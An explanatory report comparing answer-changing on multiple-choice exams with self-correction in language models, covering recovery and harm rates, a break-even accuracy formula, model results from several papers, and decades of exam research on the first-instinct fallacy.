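# When Re-checking an Answer Helps or Hurts, in Exams and in Language Models

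## How to count helpful and harmful changes

Answer changing means replacing an answer one has already given with a different one. Researchers have studied it since 1928, mostly on multiple-choice exams, because an answer key shows whether each change helped and because students often hear that they should trust their first instinct. In the past few years, computer scientists have studied a similar question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model answers a question, is told to check its work, and answers again. Researchers call this self-correction when the model gets no new information between the two answers (no search results, no calculator, no hint from someone who knows the answer).

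On exams, changing answers mostly helps. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that none of the 33 studies in a review of the exam research found that it left test takers worse off. Results are much less consistent for language models told to re-check their answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 29 freely downloadable models a second pass at three benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers). Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on one benchmark, 10 of 28 on another and 9 of 26 on the third. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models the same three two-pass tasks. The people improved on all three, but none of the models improved consistently.

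Exam researchers usually count answer changes, while model researchers usually compare total scores before and after re-checking. Converting one measure into the other takes some care, so a direct comparison of their results doesn't show that people are better than models at re-checking answers, though they may be.

### What leaves a trace

On paper exams, researchers can count answer changes from the marks students leave. Kuepper-Tetzel's *To Revise Your First Answer On A Multiple-Choice Test, Or Not* describes researchers who searched 157 physiology and biology exams for eraser marks and scratch-outs, then sorted each change by its result. To rely less on interpreting marks, Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007), in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, told 79 medical students in Munich to write down every change as they made it. They still had to discard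 39 items, about a tenth of those with changes, because the sequence of answers was unclear. Neither method counts the answers a student reviews and keeps, because these leave no mark on the sheet.

Exam software closes that gap by logging every answer change. In Tufts Now's *What's Best for Multiple Choice Exams?* (2019), the dentistry professor Gerard Kugel, whose team used such software, complains that earlier researchers had no real answer-tracking data. The largest set of logs in this report comes from *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019), which covers 27,830 candidates for a US medical licence. In a one-hour block of the exam, the average candidate went back to 16 questions, a little over a third of the total, and changed the answer to only 1.4 of them.

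Even with a complete log, researchers have to define what counts as a change. Ouyang and colleagues compared the answer a candidate had chosen when first leaving a question with the final answer, and mostly ignored anything in between. They did not count filling in a blank or switching answers before moving on to another question, since such a switch could be a slip of the hand.

For a model, the experimenter creates the record. Zhang's procedure is typical. The model answers a question, then receives it again with its previous answer and an instruction. The default instruction asks for a quick double-check and adds "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." A script extracts the final answer from each response and compares both with the answer key. The model therefore re-checks every question, doubtful or not, whereas an examinee chooses which questions to reopen.

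### Two rates and a break-even point

Scoring each question before and after the second look gives four possible outcomes. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. Exam researchers divide the answers that stay wrong into those the examinee kept and those the examinee changed to a different wrong answer, which is called a wrong-to-wrong change. Wrong-to-wrong changes made up more than a quarter of the changes in Ouyang and colleagues' logs, but they do not affect the score. They cannot happen on a yes/no question.

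Two rates summarise the outcomes:

- The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of wrong first answers that the second look makes right.
- The harm rate, *h*, is the share of right first answers that the second look makes wrong.

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that re-checking corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Most of the confusion in this subject comes from forgetting that the two rates have different denominators. If the recovery rate is 35% and the harm rate is 5%, whether re-checking raises the score depends on how many answers were wrong and how many were right to begin with.

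Suppose there are *N* questions and the share of right first answers is *a*. Then (1 − *a*)*N* answers start out wrong, and the second look repairs a fraction *r* of them. Another *aN* start out right, and it spoils a fraction *h* of those. Subtract the losses from the gains, divide by *N*, and the result is

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

The second look breaks even when this equals zero, that is, when *r* − *ar* = *ah*. Moving the terms in *a* to one side gives *r* = *a*(*r* + *h*), and so

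break-even accuracy = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

Re-checking raises the score when first-answer accuracy is below the break-even point and lowers it when accuracy is above. The break-even point is 50% if the recovery and harm rates are equal, and 80% if the recovery rate is four times the harm rate. Re-checking is safe at every level of accuracy only if it corrects some wrong answers and never makes a right answer wrong.

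Several researchers count changes this way but use different names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, write accuracy after the second pass as a weighted sum of a "confidence level", which is 1 − *h*, and a "critique score", which is *r*. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls the harm rate a cave rate, because the model reconsiders after a user expresses doubt, and states the break-even rule in the form above. On a set of science questions in Lee's paper, OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% accuracy, above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, though the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain. On the same kind of questions, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, below its break-even accuracy of 93.2%, and gained 3.9 points.

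*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) rearranges the rule to show how large the recovery rate must be for re-checking to break even at a given harm rate. It must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the harm rate, where *a* is first-answer accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Since the recovery rate cannot exceed 100%, a model or student with 95% first-answer accuracy will lose marks if re-checking spoils more than one in nineteen right answers, even if it repairs every error.

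### Two models that repair the same share of errors

Zhang's counts for two of Meta's Llama models show how much the starting point matters. The larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Llama-3.1-8B answered GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The break-even figures are calculated from these counts.

| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
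|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 2,762 | 186 |
| Right, became wrong | 159 | 44 |
| Wrong, became right | 122 | 381 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 227 | 708 |
| First-answer accuracy | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Break-even accuracy | 86.5% | 64.6% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

Both models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with about a twentieth for the 70B model, yet only the 8B model's overall accuracy improved.

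The results differ because the models started with different numbers of right and wrong answers. The 70B model began with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. Repairing 35.0% of the wrong answers added 3.7 points to its score, while spoiling 5.4% of the right ones took away 4.9. The 8B model began with 230 right answers and 1,089 wrong ones. Its repairs added 28.9 points, and its high harm rate took away just 3.3 because it had so few right answers to spoil. Under the rule, the 70B model started a little above its break-even accuracy, and the 8B model started far below its own.

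If the 8B model had kept its two rates but started from the 70B model's accuracy of 89.3%, the second look would have lowered its accuracy by 13.4 points. With its own rates and the 8B model's starting accuracy of 17.4%, the 70B model would have gained 27.9 points.

The formula is exact for any set of answers already scored, but applying the rates to new questions assumes that they stay the same, and often they don't. Reitich argues that the rates belong to a whole procedure (the model, the instruction, the questions and the scoring rule together) and never to a model alone. Zhang's results support this. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K but lost about one point on BoolQ, where it began at 83.9%.

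Zhang estimates that the 70B model's loss is plausibly between 0.1 and 2.1 points, so it is small but probably real. The 8B model's gain, at 22.9 to 28.4 points, is statistically secure, but its meaning is less certain because the model's first score of 17.4% on grade-school arithmetic is suspiciously low. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for a model of the same size from the previous Llama generation.

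The script that reads the answers may create some of the apparent changes. Zhang's scoring counts an answer as wrong if the model runs out of space or gives its result in a form the script cannot read. A readable second answer then looks like a repaired mistake, even if the model had the right number the first time. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated changes in readability from changes in content by counting separately the questions on which both answers were readable. In the 12 settings where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, changes in readability moved the score more than changes in content did. They could raise or lower the score, since a right answer followed by an unreadable one counts as a harmful change.

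Zhang checked every record for unreadable answers in two other GSM8K runs and found few, but did not check this run that way. The 8B model's results therefore illustrate the break-even rule well, but they are rather weak evidence that a small model can find and fix a third of its arithmetic errors.

### Why one number is not enough

Exam studies often report the ratio of wrong-to-right to right-to-wrong changes. A ratio above one always means a gain, but the ratio is a poor guide to the size of that gain. Zhang's counts for another model, Olmo-3.1-32B, on BoolQ give 2.4 repairs for every harm and a gain of 1.7 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the ratio is not much higher, at 3.0, but the gain is 6.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues found about one and a half helpful changes for every harmful one among the medical candidates, but the average score rose by only 0.4 of a percentage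 point because candidates changed so few answers.

Worse, the ratio changes with first-answer accuracy even when the recovery and harm rates stay the same. The 70B model's ratio on BoolQ was 0.77, but with the same rates and a first-answer accuracy of 17.4%, it would have been about 30. A difference in ratios between an easy test and a hard one may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tests rather than the quality of the re-checking.

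A net score has the opposite weakness, because it gives the size of the effect but not the changes that produced it. In Zhang's GSM8K runs, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before the second pass and 533 after, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 to 1,216. None of OLMo's answers changed between right and wrong, as the procedure kept the previous answer by default. Phi corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31. A way to tell the helpful changes from the harmful ones in advance could have added up to 27 right answers to Phi's first-pass total and none to OLMo's.

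Readers often cannot calculate these rates from the published totals. Reitich gives the example of a well-known 2024 result in which GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after self-correction. Nine answers were wrong at first. The model could have fixed none of them and spoiled eight correct ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen. Its recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and its harm rate from about 4% to 9%.

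The final score alone also doesn't show how well a model corrects itself. Yang and colleagues found that after a second pass on GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama3-8B-Instruct's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Judged only by final score, GPT-4 Turbo would look like the better self-corrector. It did keep a larger share of its right answers, with a harm rate of about 3% against Llama's 8%, but it fixed a smaller share of its wrong ones, with a recovery rate of 24% against 45%.

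Exam studies seldom report recovery and harm rates, but Bauer and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate. Their students had about 65% of answers right before any changes. They then corrected roughly 8% of their wrong answers and spoiled roughly 1.6% of their right ones, which puts the break-even accuracy near 83%. The students corrected a much smaller share of their errors than Llama-3.1-70B did, but their scores still rose, partly because they changed so few right answers to wrong ones and partly because they started well below the break-even accuracy.

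The comparison is not fully like for like because the students' rates include every question on the exam, even those that nobody reconsidered. The 8% therefore reflects both how willing students were to reconsider questions and how well they corrected their answers. A class starting at 90% would lose marks by changing answers if it had the same rates, but its rates may differ. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, the highest-scoring candidates had the best ratio of helpful to harmful changes, even though they had fewer wrong answers to correct.

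## The case for changing answers in exams

An examinee who rechecks an answer, decides it is wrong and sees a better option should switch. Merry, Elenchin and Surma gave much the same advice at the end of their 2021 study of biology exams, according to *Should Students Change Answers?*, a TAPP Radio podcast episode about the paper. The advice does not support switching at random or to use up spare time, and nearly all the evidence behind it comes from changes that examinees chose to make.

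### The record since 1928

In 1928 Lehman published an article on whether changing initial answers on a true-false test helps. Kim (2018), in *Apples to Oranges*, treats it as the first of many studies that found gains.

Mathews followed in 1929 with an article on "erroneous first impressions". According to Ouyang and colleagues' summary, examinees raised their scores 53% of the time by changing answers, although 86% of students had expected no benefit. The other 47% includes changes that left the score the same as well as changes that lowered it. Ouyang and colleagues give an equivalent figure of 51% for *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005).

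In 1984 Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger reviewed 33 studies and concluded, according to Kim's summary, that changing answers is beneficial, contrary to popular belief. Students in those studies changed between 2% and 9% of their answers, according to Bauer and colleagues. *Multiple-Choice Tests*, a popular article on the research, reports that none of the 33 studies found that people lowered their scores by changing answers. This is hard to attribute to luck, because if changes had no effect on average, a fair number of the studies should have found a net loss by chance. Selective publication could hide some losses, but it is not obvious why journals would have rejected a study that supported the popular advice against changing answers, since that result would have been news in the field.

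Ten years after the review, Waddell and Blankenship published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 75 studies. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, report that 57% of the answer changes in it were wrong-to-right and 21% were right-to-wrong. By subtraction, the remaining 22% were wrong-to-wrong. Examinees therefore made about 2.7 helpful changes for every harmful one.

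Procop and colleagues also describe a small study in which Johnson counted students instead of changes. In it, 71 students made more helpful changes than harmful ones, 31 made more harmful changes, three made equal numbers of both, and 32 changed nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues knew of only one published study with the opposite conclusion, and its authors withdrew the result after finding an error in their analysis.

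### Why a simple count is good evidence

Counting changes seems crude because it has no control group. Students who change many answers may differ from students who change few, and those differences, rather than the changes themselves, may explain the gains.

Kim's response starts from the usual definition of a causal effect, which is the difference between what happened after an action and what would have happened without it. Researchers can normally see only one of the two. They can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, so medical trials need a second group of patients. A changed exam answer is unusual because researchers can score both the final answer and the first one, which shows what the student would have got by leaving it alone.

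The effect of each change is then plain arithmetic: plus one mark for a wrong-to-right change, minus one for a right-to-wrong change and zero for a wrong-to-wrong change. Averaging over all the changes gives

average gain per change = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / all changes

For the 75 pooled studies, that comes to 0.36 marks per change. The figure doesn't depend on assumptions about the students' ability, because it compares two answers by the same student to the same question. It covers only the answers that students changed, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had also changed the ones they kept.

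The counts also show that students could pick out answers that were more likely than average to be wrong. In Bauer and colleagues' exam, about 65% of first answers were right. If the students had chosen at random which answers to change, about 65% of their changes would have replaced a right answer, but only about a fifth did.

The Munich students were also better than chance at choosing the replacement. On a question with five options, a student who abandons a wrong answer and guesses among the other four has a 25% chance of being right. Some questions in the Munich exam had as many as fifteen options, so Bauer and colleagues put the average chance at 20%. They compare this with the 48.2% of first changes that went from wrong to right, and attribute the difference to partial knowledge, since a student who doesn't know the answer may still know enough to rule out some options. Their comparison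 understates the students' success, because the 48.2% is a share of all first changes, including those that started from a right answer and so could not have gone from wrong to right. Of the changes that started from a wrong answer, more than 60% reached the right one. The figure was 61% for the medical licensing candidates studied by Ouyang and colleagues.

A second look can draw on more than partial knowledge. Students also change answers because they misread the question or marked the wrong option, as Krista Rompolski points out on the TAPP Radio episode where she presents Merry and colleagues' paper. Someone who notices on rereading that a question asks which statement is *false* has information they lacked when they first answered, and no good reason to keep that answer.

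### Results from classrooms

Most of the modern studies come from university courses. Bauer and colleagues gave their 79 students a 78-question exam, and 72 of them changed at least one answer. Averaged over those 72 students, 48.2% of first changes were wrong-to-right, 21.6% were right-to-wrong and 30.2% were wrong-to-wrong. On average, each student made 2.3 helpful changes and 0.9 harmful ones, gaining 1.4 marks. Individual results ranged from a loss of two marks to a gain of eight. These figures cover only the first change to each question because further changes to the same question improved scores much less.

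Baştürk (2011), in *Impact of Answer-Switching Behavior on Multiple-Choice Test Scores in Higher Education*, had two judges check the answer cards of 207 education students for eraser marks. On a 20-question midterm, they found 171 changes, of which 101 were wrong-to-right, 42 right-to-wrong and 28 wrong-to-wrong. Of the 108 students who changed an answer, 68 gained marks, 12 lost marks and 28 ended with the same score. The net gain was 59 marks, or about 1.4 percentage points per student across all 207.

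Merry and colleagues ran the search of 157 exams that Kuepper-Tetzel describes. The exams came from courses in biology, neuroscience, and human anatomy and physiology at one university in Pennsylvania. Students made 2.8 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong one. Brittin and Mistry (1988), in *Does it pay to change answers on objective tests?*, had found almost the same ratio in a food and nutrition course.

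Counting eraser marks misses some changed answers. Baştürk notes that the marks show up only when a student has pressed hard enough. Students may also leave a question blank while they make up their minds, and 70% of the students in an earlier study that Bauer and colleagues cite said they had done so. Students therefore change their minds more often than studies of paper exams report. But the direction of the result would be wrong only if the missing changes had gone much worse than the visible ones.

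Computer records make that unlikely. Vispoel's *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests* (1998) used computer tests, some of which chose each question based on how the examinee had done so far. Two-thirds of examinees changed at least one answer, and those whose changes raised their estimated ability outnumbered those whose changes lowered it by 2.55 to 1. The dental school team described by Tufts Now logged seven exams taken by 160 students. Nearly 65% of the changes were from wrong to right, and just over 10% were from right to wrong.

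The table compares these results with those from the US medical licensing exam. A dash marks a figure missing from the source, and some ratios are calculated from the sources' counts.

| Exam | Source | Share of answers changed | Wrong-to-right changes per right-to-wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition course | Brittin and Mistry | 4% | 3 |
| Vocabulary tests | *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests* | 5.2% | 2.9 |
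| Medical students, Munich | Bauer and colleagues | 5.2% | 2.6 |
| Education course | Baştürk | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Dental students, seven exams | Tufts Now | – | about 6 |
| Biology and physiology courses | TAPP Radio | – | 2.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | Ouyang and colleagues | 3.2% | 1.5 |

In every study that counted answer changes, students changed few answers, and more changes helped than hurt. The ratio of helpful to harmful changes is much less consistent across studies. Part of that variation must come from differences in first-answer accuracy, since the ratio depends on it.

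The licensing exam has by far the largest sample and the lowest ratio, and most of the other rows describe one course or one school. A lecturer's exam may contain clumsy questions that become clear on a second reading. Professional test developers try to remove such questions, which would leave less for a second reading to fix. This is a guess, but Ouyang and colleagues note more generally that differences in how exams are written could change how much revising helps. A classroom ratio of nearly three to one is therefore a poor predictor of the ratio on a professional exam.

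### Results from high-stakes exams

For a long time there was little evidence from exams that decide admissions or careers. Fischer, Herrmann and Kopp studied a German national medical exam in 2005 and found that 55% of answer changes went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, but their sample had only 36 students.

Liu, Bridgeman and colleagues (2015) used far more data in *Investigation of Response Changes in the GRE Revised General Test*. The GRE is a computer-based admissions test for graduate school, and since 2011 test takers have been able to skip a question or return to it within a section. Sparks (2015), in *Assessment Report Roundup*, reports that the team analysed more than 17,000 verbal and quantitative sections from test takers in 12 countries. About 95% of test takers went back to questions. Among those who changed answers, 83% raised their quantitative score and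 68% raised their verbal score.

The 83% and 68% are the most favourable figures from any large exam, but they overstate the benefit of replacing one answer with another if they include people who only filled in blanks. Neither Sparks nor ETS separates those people from the ones who replaced an answer. ETS's *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2015), a press release from the company that makes the GRE, mentions that everyone who skipped a question and later completed it got the same score or a better one, since a blank has no mark to lose. Ouyang and colleagues left blanks out of their count, which could explain part of the gap between their results and these.

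ETS, whose researchers ran the study, also had a commercial interest in the finding. Its press release promotes the freedom to go back as something no other admissions test offered. An earlier ETS analysis of 8,000 test takers, reported in Education Week (2013), found gains for 71.7% of students on quantitative questions and 77.1% on verbal ones. A large majority gained in both studies, but the share was higher for verbal questions in the earlier one and for quantitative questions in the later one, so the difference between subjects probably means little.

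Ouyang and colleagues' study of the US medical licensing exam shows most clearly how much candidates gain by changing answers. The exam had eight one-hour blocks of 40 to 45 questions, and candidates could return to a question only before finishing its block. The researchers analysed the fourth block, then repeated the analysis on the eighth in case tired candidates behaved differently.

In the fourth block, 99% of the 27,830 candidates went back to at least one question and 68% changed at least one answer. Candidates revisited 36.4% of the questions and changed their answer on 8.8% of those. The average candidate made 0.59 wrong-to-right changes and 0.40 right-to-wrong changes, a net gain of 0.19 marks on a block of about 44 questions. In the eighth block, the averages were 0.60 and 0.40.

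If the gain was similar in all eight blocks, the average candidate gained about one and a half marks in total on an exam of roughly 350 questions. Ouyang and colleagues say this makes no important difference to most candidates' results. It could still decide whether a candidate at the pass mark passes, and about 13% of the candidates failed.

Each change gained 0.14 marks on average, less than half the gain per change in the Munich exam. This is a good reason not to expect much from revising, but not a reason to keep an answer that now looks wrong, because a candidate who has already gone back to a question and found a better answer gives up very little by switching.

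### Why a sizeable minority loses

Of the licensing candidates who changed any answers in the fourth block, 44.7% raised their score by doing so, 27.8% lowered it and 27.5% left it the same. The losses were about as large as the gains, at 2.8 percentage points on the block compared with 3.2.

The fact that many candidates lost marks doesn't show that changing answers suits some people and harms others. Luck would produce a large group of losers even if every candidate were equally good at revising, because each made so few changes. Candidates who changed anything changed about two answers in the block, and some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another. Among the changes that affected the score, about 60% helped and 40% hurt, so a candidate with just one such change had about a 40% chance of losing a mark.

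The odds of a net gain over a net loss improve as changes add up. Over the whole exam, the average candidate would make about eight changes that affect the score. If each independently has a 60% chance of helping, the candidate has a 59% chance of a net gain, a 23% chance of finishing level and a 17% chance of a net loss. Real changes are not independent, and candidates differ in skill, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show that a loss in one block is weak evidence that a candidate should stop changing answers.

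The Tufts dental students fit this pattern. Their changes were more likely to help, and the researchers added up the results of seven exams instead of one hour of one exam. Across those exams, 159 of the 160 students (99.4%) gained more points than they lost by changing answers.

Merry and colleagues followed the same students across two exams to look for people whose changes reliably hurt them. Students who changed many answers on the first exam tended to change many on the second, but how well a student's changes turned out on the first exam did not predict how well they turned out on the second. The researchers found no evidence that changing answers consistently helped some students and consistently harmed others. With only two exams and a handful of changes on each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between students. Still, a student who lost marks by changing answers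 on one exam has little reason to expect the same on the next.

### Whether examinees should change more answers

Everything so far concerns changes that examinees chose to make, usually after years of being told to be careful. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this caution may explain the good results. Perhaps examinees change an answer only when they are quite sure, and their changes would be less successful if they became bolder. The current rate of changing answers could be close to ideal or too low. Counting changes cannot show which, because the count includes only the changes that cautious people made.

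In an experiment, Bauer and colleagues randomly chose 41 of the 79 students before the Munich exam and told them that changing an answer once, when in doubt, is statistically beneficial. They did not tell the other 38 this. The informed students made an average of 4.8 first changes, compared with 3.3 in the other group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The informed students gained 1.8 marks from their changes, or about 0.38 per change, while the others gained 0.91 marks, or about 0.28 per change. The slightly higher gain per change suggests that the advice did not push students into reckless changes, and that the additional changes were at least as good as the usual ones. Bauer and colleagues calculate that the difference between the groups would be worth about three and a half marks on the 320-question German national exam.

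That projection relies heavily on a small experiment. The difference in marks gained narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between the two groups' final scores (53.1 and 51.8 out of 78) could easily have been due to chance. Both groups also had to write down every change, so even the uninformed students knew that someone was interested in changed answers.

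Earlier attempts to influence students had mixed results. Bauer and colleagues cite two studies, by Foote and Belinky (1972) and Prinsell, Ramsey and Ramsey (1994), in which instruction made no relevant difference to how many answers students changed or how much they gained. In a third, by Sutton (1982), systematic instruction led students to change more answers and gain marks overall. As Bauer and colleagues report them, none of the four experiments found that encouraging students to change answers lowered their scores. There is therefore a strong case for acting on a specific doubt, but the evidence for changing more answers than examinees already do comes from a few small experiments and is weak at most.

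## The case for keeping the first answer

Students who have studied can often recognise the right option without being able to explain why it is right, so on a second look they may change it to a wrong one. Krista Rompolski makes a version of this argument on TAPP Radio. She tells her students that if they learned the material but never practised recalling it, they may pick the correct option, feel unsure because they don't know why they recognise it, and talk themselves out of it.

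Jain, Patel and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *A Strategic Approach to Succeed on Clinical Case-Based Multiple-Choice Exams*, a guide for people who coach medical students. Students who dwell on the other options can convince themselves that a plausible wrong one is right. Students also make rushed changes when they return to flagged questions at the end of an exam, and very anxious students may be especially prone to second-guessing.

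Procop and colleagues surveyed directors of US pathology training programmes in early 2025 and heard much the same. Fifteen of the 87 directors who replied had warned their trainees that changing an answer is more likely to spoil a right one than to correct a wrong one. Six of the fifteen said that instincts are best, especially when people are unsure, five said that nervous people overthink, and four said that they had seen it happen.

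The warning against changing answers would be correct if students changed them for no reason, because on a test where most first answers are right, random changes would spoil more answers than they fixed. Barron's guide to the SAT, a US college admissions test, told students not to change answers capriciously because "more often than not, students change right answers to wrong ones" ("Tactic No. 12", quoted in Barking Up the Wrong Tree's *When taking a test, should you change that answer*, 2012). The exam record shows that this claim is false of the changes students actually make.

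### How common the belief is

Other guides leave out the qualification. Barron's GRE guide, as quoted by Wirtz and colleagues, advised "great caution" about any change, on the grounds that many students who change answers change to a wrong one. Many students do, but more of them change from a wrong answer to a right one. Ouyang and colleagues found similar advice in *First Aid for the USMLE Step 1*, a guide to the US medical licensing exams.

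About three in four students believe changing answers will lower their scores, according to Wirtz and colleagues. They also cite a survey of faculty at Texas A&M University in which 55% thought a change was likely to lower the score and 16% thought it would raise it.

More recent surveys are less lopsided. Inside Higher Ed reports that 59% of the test takers whom ETS surveyed alongside its GRE research thought their first answer was more likely to be correct. This is a slightly unfair test of the belief, since first answers on an exam usually are correct, and someone could agree and still be willing to change a doubtful one. Merry, Elenchin and Surma asked students and faculty at their own university how changing answers affects scores. According to TAPP Radio's summary, 51% of the 318 students who replied thought it helped, and about a quarter thought it hurt. Among the 97 faculty, the most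 common view, held by about 36%, was that it usually hurt. The students may not be typical, because only one in seven of the roughly 2,300 who received the survey answered it.

Of the 87 pathology directors, 80 had heard the warning and 58 had received it from a mentor. Only 22 believed it, 23 did not, and 42 didn't know. Teachers who give advice often have little to base it on. *Assessment of Examination "Answer Changing" Behavior in Nursing Students*, by Bultas, Rubbelke and colleagues, reports 22 responses from faculty at one nursing school. Five told students not to change answers, eight told them to change only under certain conditions, and the rest left it to the student's judgement or gave no advice. Asked where their advice came from, seven named their own experience as nurse educators and seven named no source.

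Kevin Patton, who teaches anatomy and physiology and hosts the podcast TAPP Radio, posted test-taking tips online for his students, including a warning against changing their first answers. Another instructor wrote to him that the research showed otherwise. Patton thought that couldn't be right, but he looked it up and took the advice down. He admits on the podcast that part of him still wants to give it.

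### Four studies of the first-instinct fallacy

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller called the belief the first-instinct fallacy. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* tries to explain its survival through counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things would have gone if one had acted differently. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one can easily imagine having left it alone, while a student who keeps a wrong answer loses the same mark but has no action to wish undone. If changing a right answer therefore causes more regret, students will remember it more easily and think such changes are more common than they are.

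Wirtz and colleagues describe the four studies that tested this chain. They began by comparing beliefs with results. Coders examined the midterm exams of 1,561 introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changes, of which 51% were wrong-to-right, 25% right-to-wrong and 23% wrong-to-wrong. Students made about two changes each, for an average net gain of about half a mark. But test takers thought that a change would most likely produce a wrong answer, that changing would hurt more people than it helped, and that when torn between two options, their first choice was probably right.

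To measure regret, the researchers asked undergraduates to imagine losing a mark on a very important multiple-choice exam, either by switching away from a right answer or by sticking with a wrong one. By a wide margin, the participants judged switching to be more regrettable, foolish and avoidable. An imagined exam is weak evidence of what people feel after a real one, but the result fits other work on regret. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, cite several earlier studies for the point that people regret mistaken actions more than equally harmful failures to act. The researcher Geir Kirkebøen says the same of changed answers in the University of Oslo's *The cost of changing your mind*.

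In the memory study, participants spent 30 minutes on difficult SAT or GRE questions. When they were unsure, they could select two answers, and they then marked which had been their first instinct. This let the researchers compare switching with sticking on questions where the participant was in doubt, which isn't possible with eraser marks. Participants who stuck with their first instinct were wrong more often than those who switched, but participants later remembered switching as the choice that had been wrong more often.

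Instinct did worse on these uncertain answers, which is evidence against trusting it most when certainty is low, as some pathology directors do. But the participants chose when to switch, so the study doesn't show that they would have gained by switching every time.

Their false memories could have arisen because a few of the answers they changed from right to wrong were on questions that mattered more to them, or because they never worked out the true tally. In the last study, the researchers staged a game show modelled on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* and arranged the results so that two contestants had the same number of right and wrong answers. Some participants saw a contestant who repeatedly switched from a right first instinct to a wrong second guess, and others saw a contestant who repeatedly stuck with a wrong first instinct.

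Participants were more frustrated by the switcher, remembered switching as having done more damage, and rated it as a worse strategy. Those who were more frustrated remembered more harm, and those who remembered more harm more firmly endorsed going with a first instinct. Because the scores were identical, the difference in memory must come from how the losses happened. The role of frustration is less certain because the researchers measured it but did not control it separately. People who already disliked switching may have reported more frustration and remembered more harm.

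### How regret can stop a good change

Regret can also affect the decision directly, even in a student with an accurate memory. Suppose a student thinks the first answer has a probability *p* of being right and another option has a probability *q*. Then

average gain from switching = *q* − *p*

and switching pays whenever *q* is larger than *p*. It makes no difference which option came to mind first. Now suppose the student minds spoiling a right answer *k* times as much as missing a repair. To keep expected regret as low as possible, the student should switch only when *q* is larger than *k* times *p*.

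A student with a *k* of 2 minds changing a right answer to a wrong one twice as much as failing to correct a wrong one. If this student gives the new option a 50% chance of being right and the first answer a 30% chance, they will keep the first answer, giving up a fifth of a mark on average. Changes in the Illinois exams were about twice as likely to help as to hurt, so a student with a *k* above 2 would have refused a change with those odds.

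Perhaps the most honest defence of always keeping a first answer is that a student may reasonably prefer fewer regrets to more marks. But this defence is about peace of mind rather than marks, because keeping a wrong answer loses the same mark as changing a right one.

People also stick with their first choice outside exams. *Myth*, Bernstein's lesson plan for psychology teachers, describes experiments in which people received lottery tickets and could then swap them for others. Most refused, even when the experimenters offered a little money to swap, although each ticket was equally likely to win. Wirtz and colleagues report that investors are similarly reluctant to abandon a first choice.

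### Why experience does not correct the belief

Most students who change answers gain by it, but the usual way of going over a test makes this hard to notice, even after hundreds of tests. Faucett (2025), in *Preparing Midwifery Students for the Certification Examination by Debunking Prevalent Test‐Taking Myths*, gives the example of a 40-question test with a pass mark of 32. A student who scores 31 looks through the nine missed questions and blames the failure on "those 2 questions I changed". The student pays less attention to the other seven, although they show more clearly that the student hasn't mastered the material.

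The list of missed questions also leaves out every successful change. If the same student had changed four other answers from wrong to right, those four would be among the 31 correct ones. Without any changes, the score would have been 29. In the Illinois exams, 51% of changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a student reviewing only the lost marks would have seen none of them. All the changes the student did see would have ended in a wrong answer, and about half of those would have replaced a right one.

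The list also includes wrong answers that the student should have changed but kept. When a student changes a right answer to a wrong one, the right option is left crossed out on the page, but a wrong answer that was kept looks like something the student didn't know, even if the student had considered the right option and rejected it.

Even students who have just revised answers successfully don't seem to learn from it. Couchman and colleagues had students in a real psychology exam mark each first answer as known or guessed and note whether they had revised it. According to PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, most revisions ended in a correct answer, yet the students still believed their first instincts were special. Overconfidence may contribute to this belief. Bernstein points out that students tend to overestimate how many answers they have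 right, and a student who thinks nearly every answer is right will expect a change to be a mistake.

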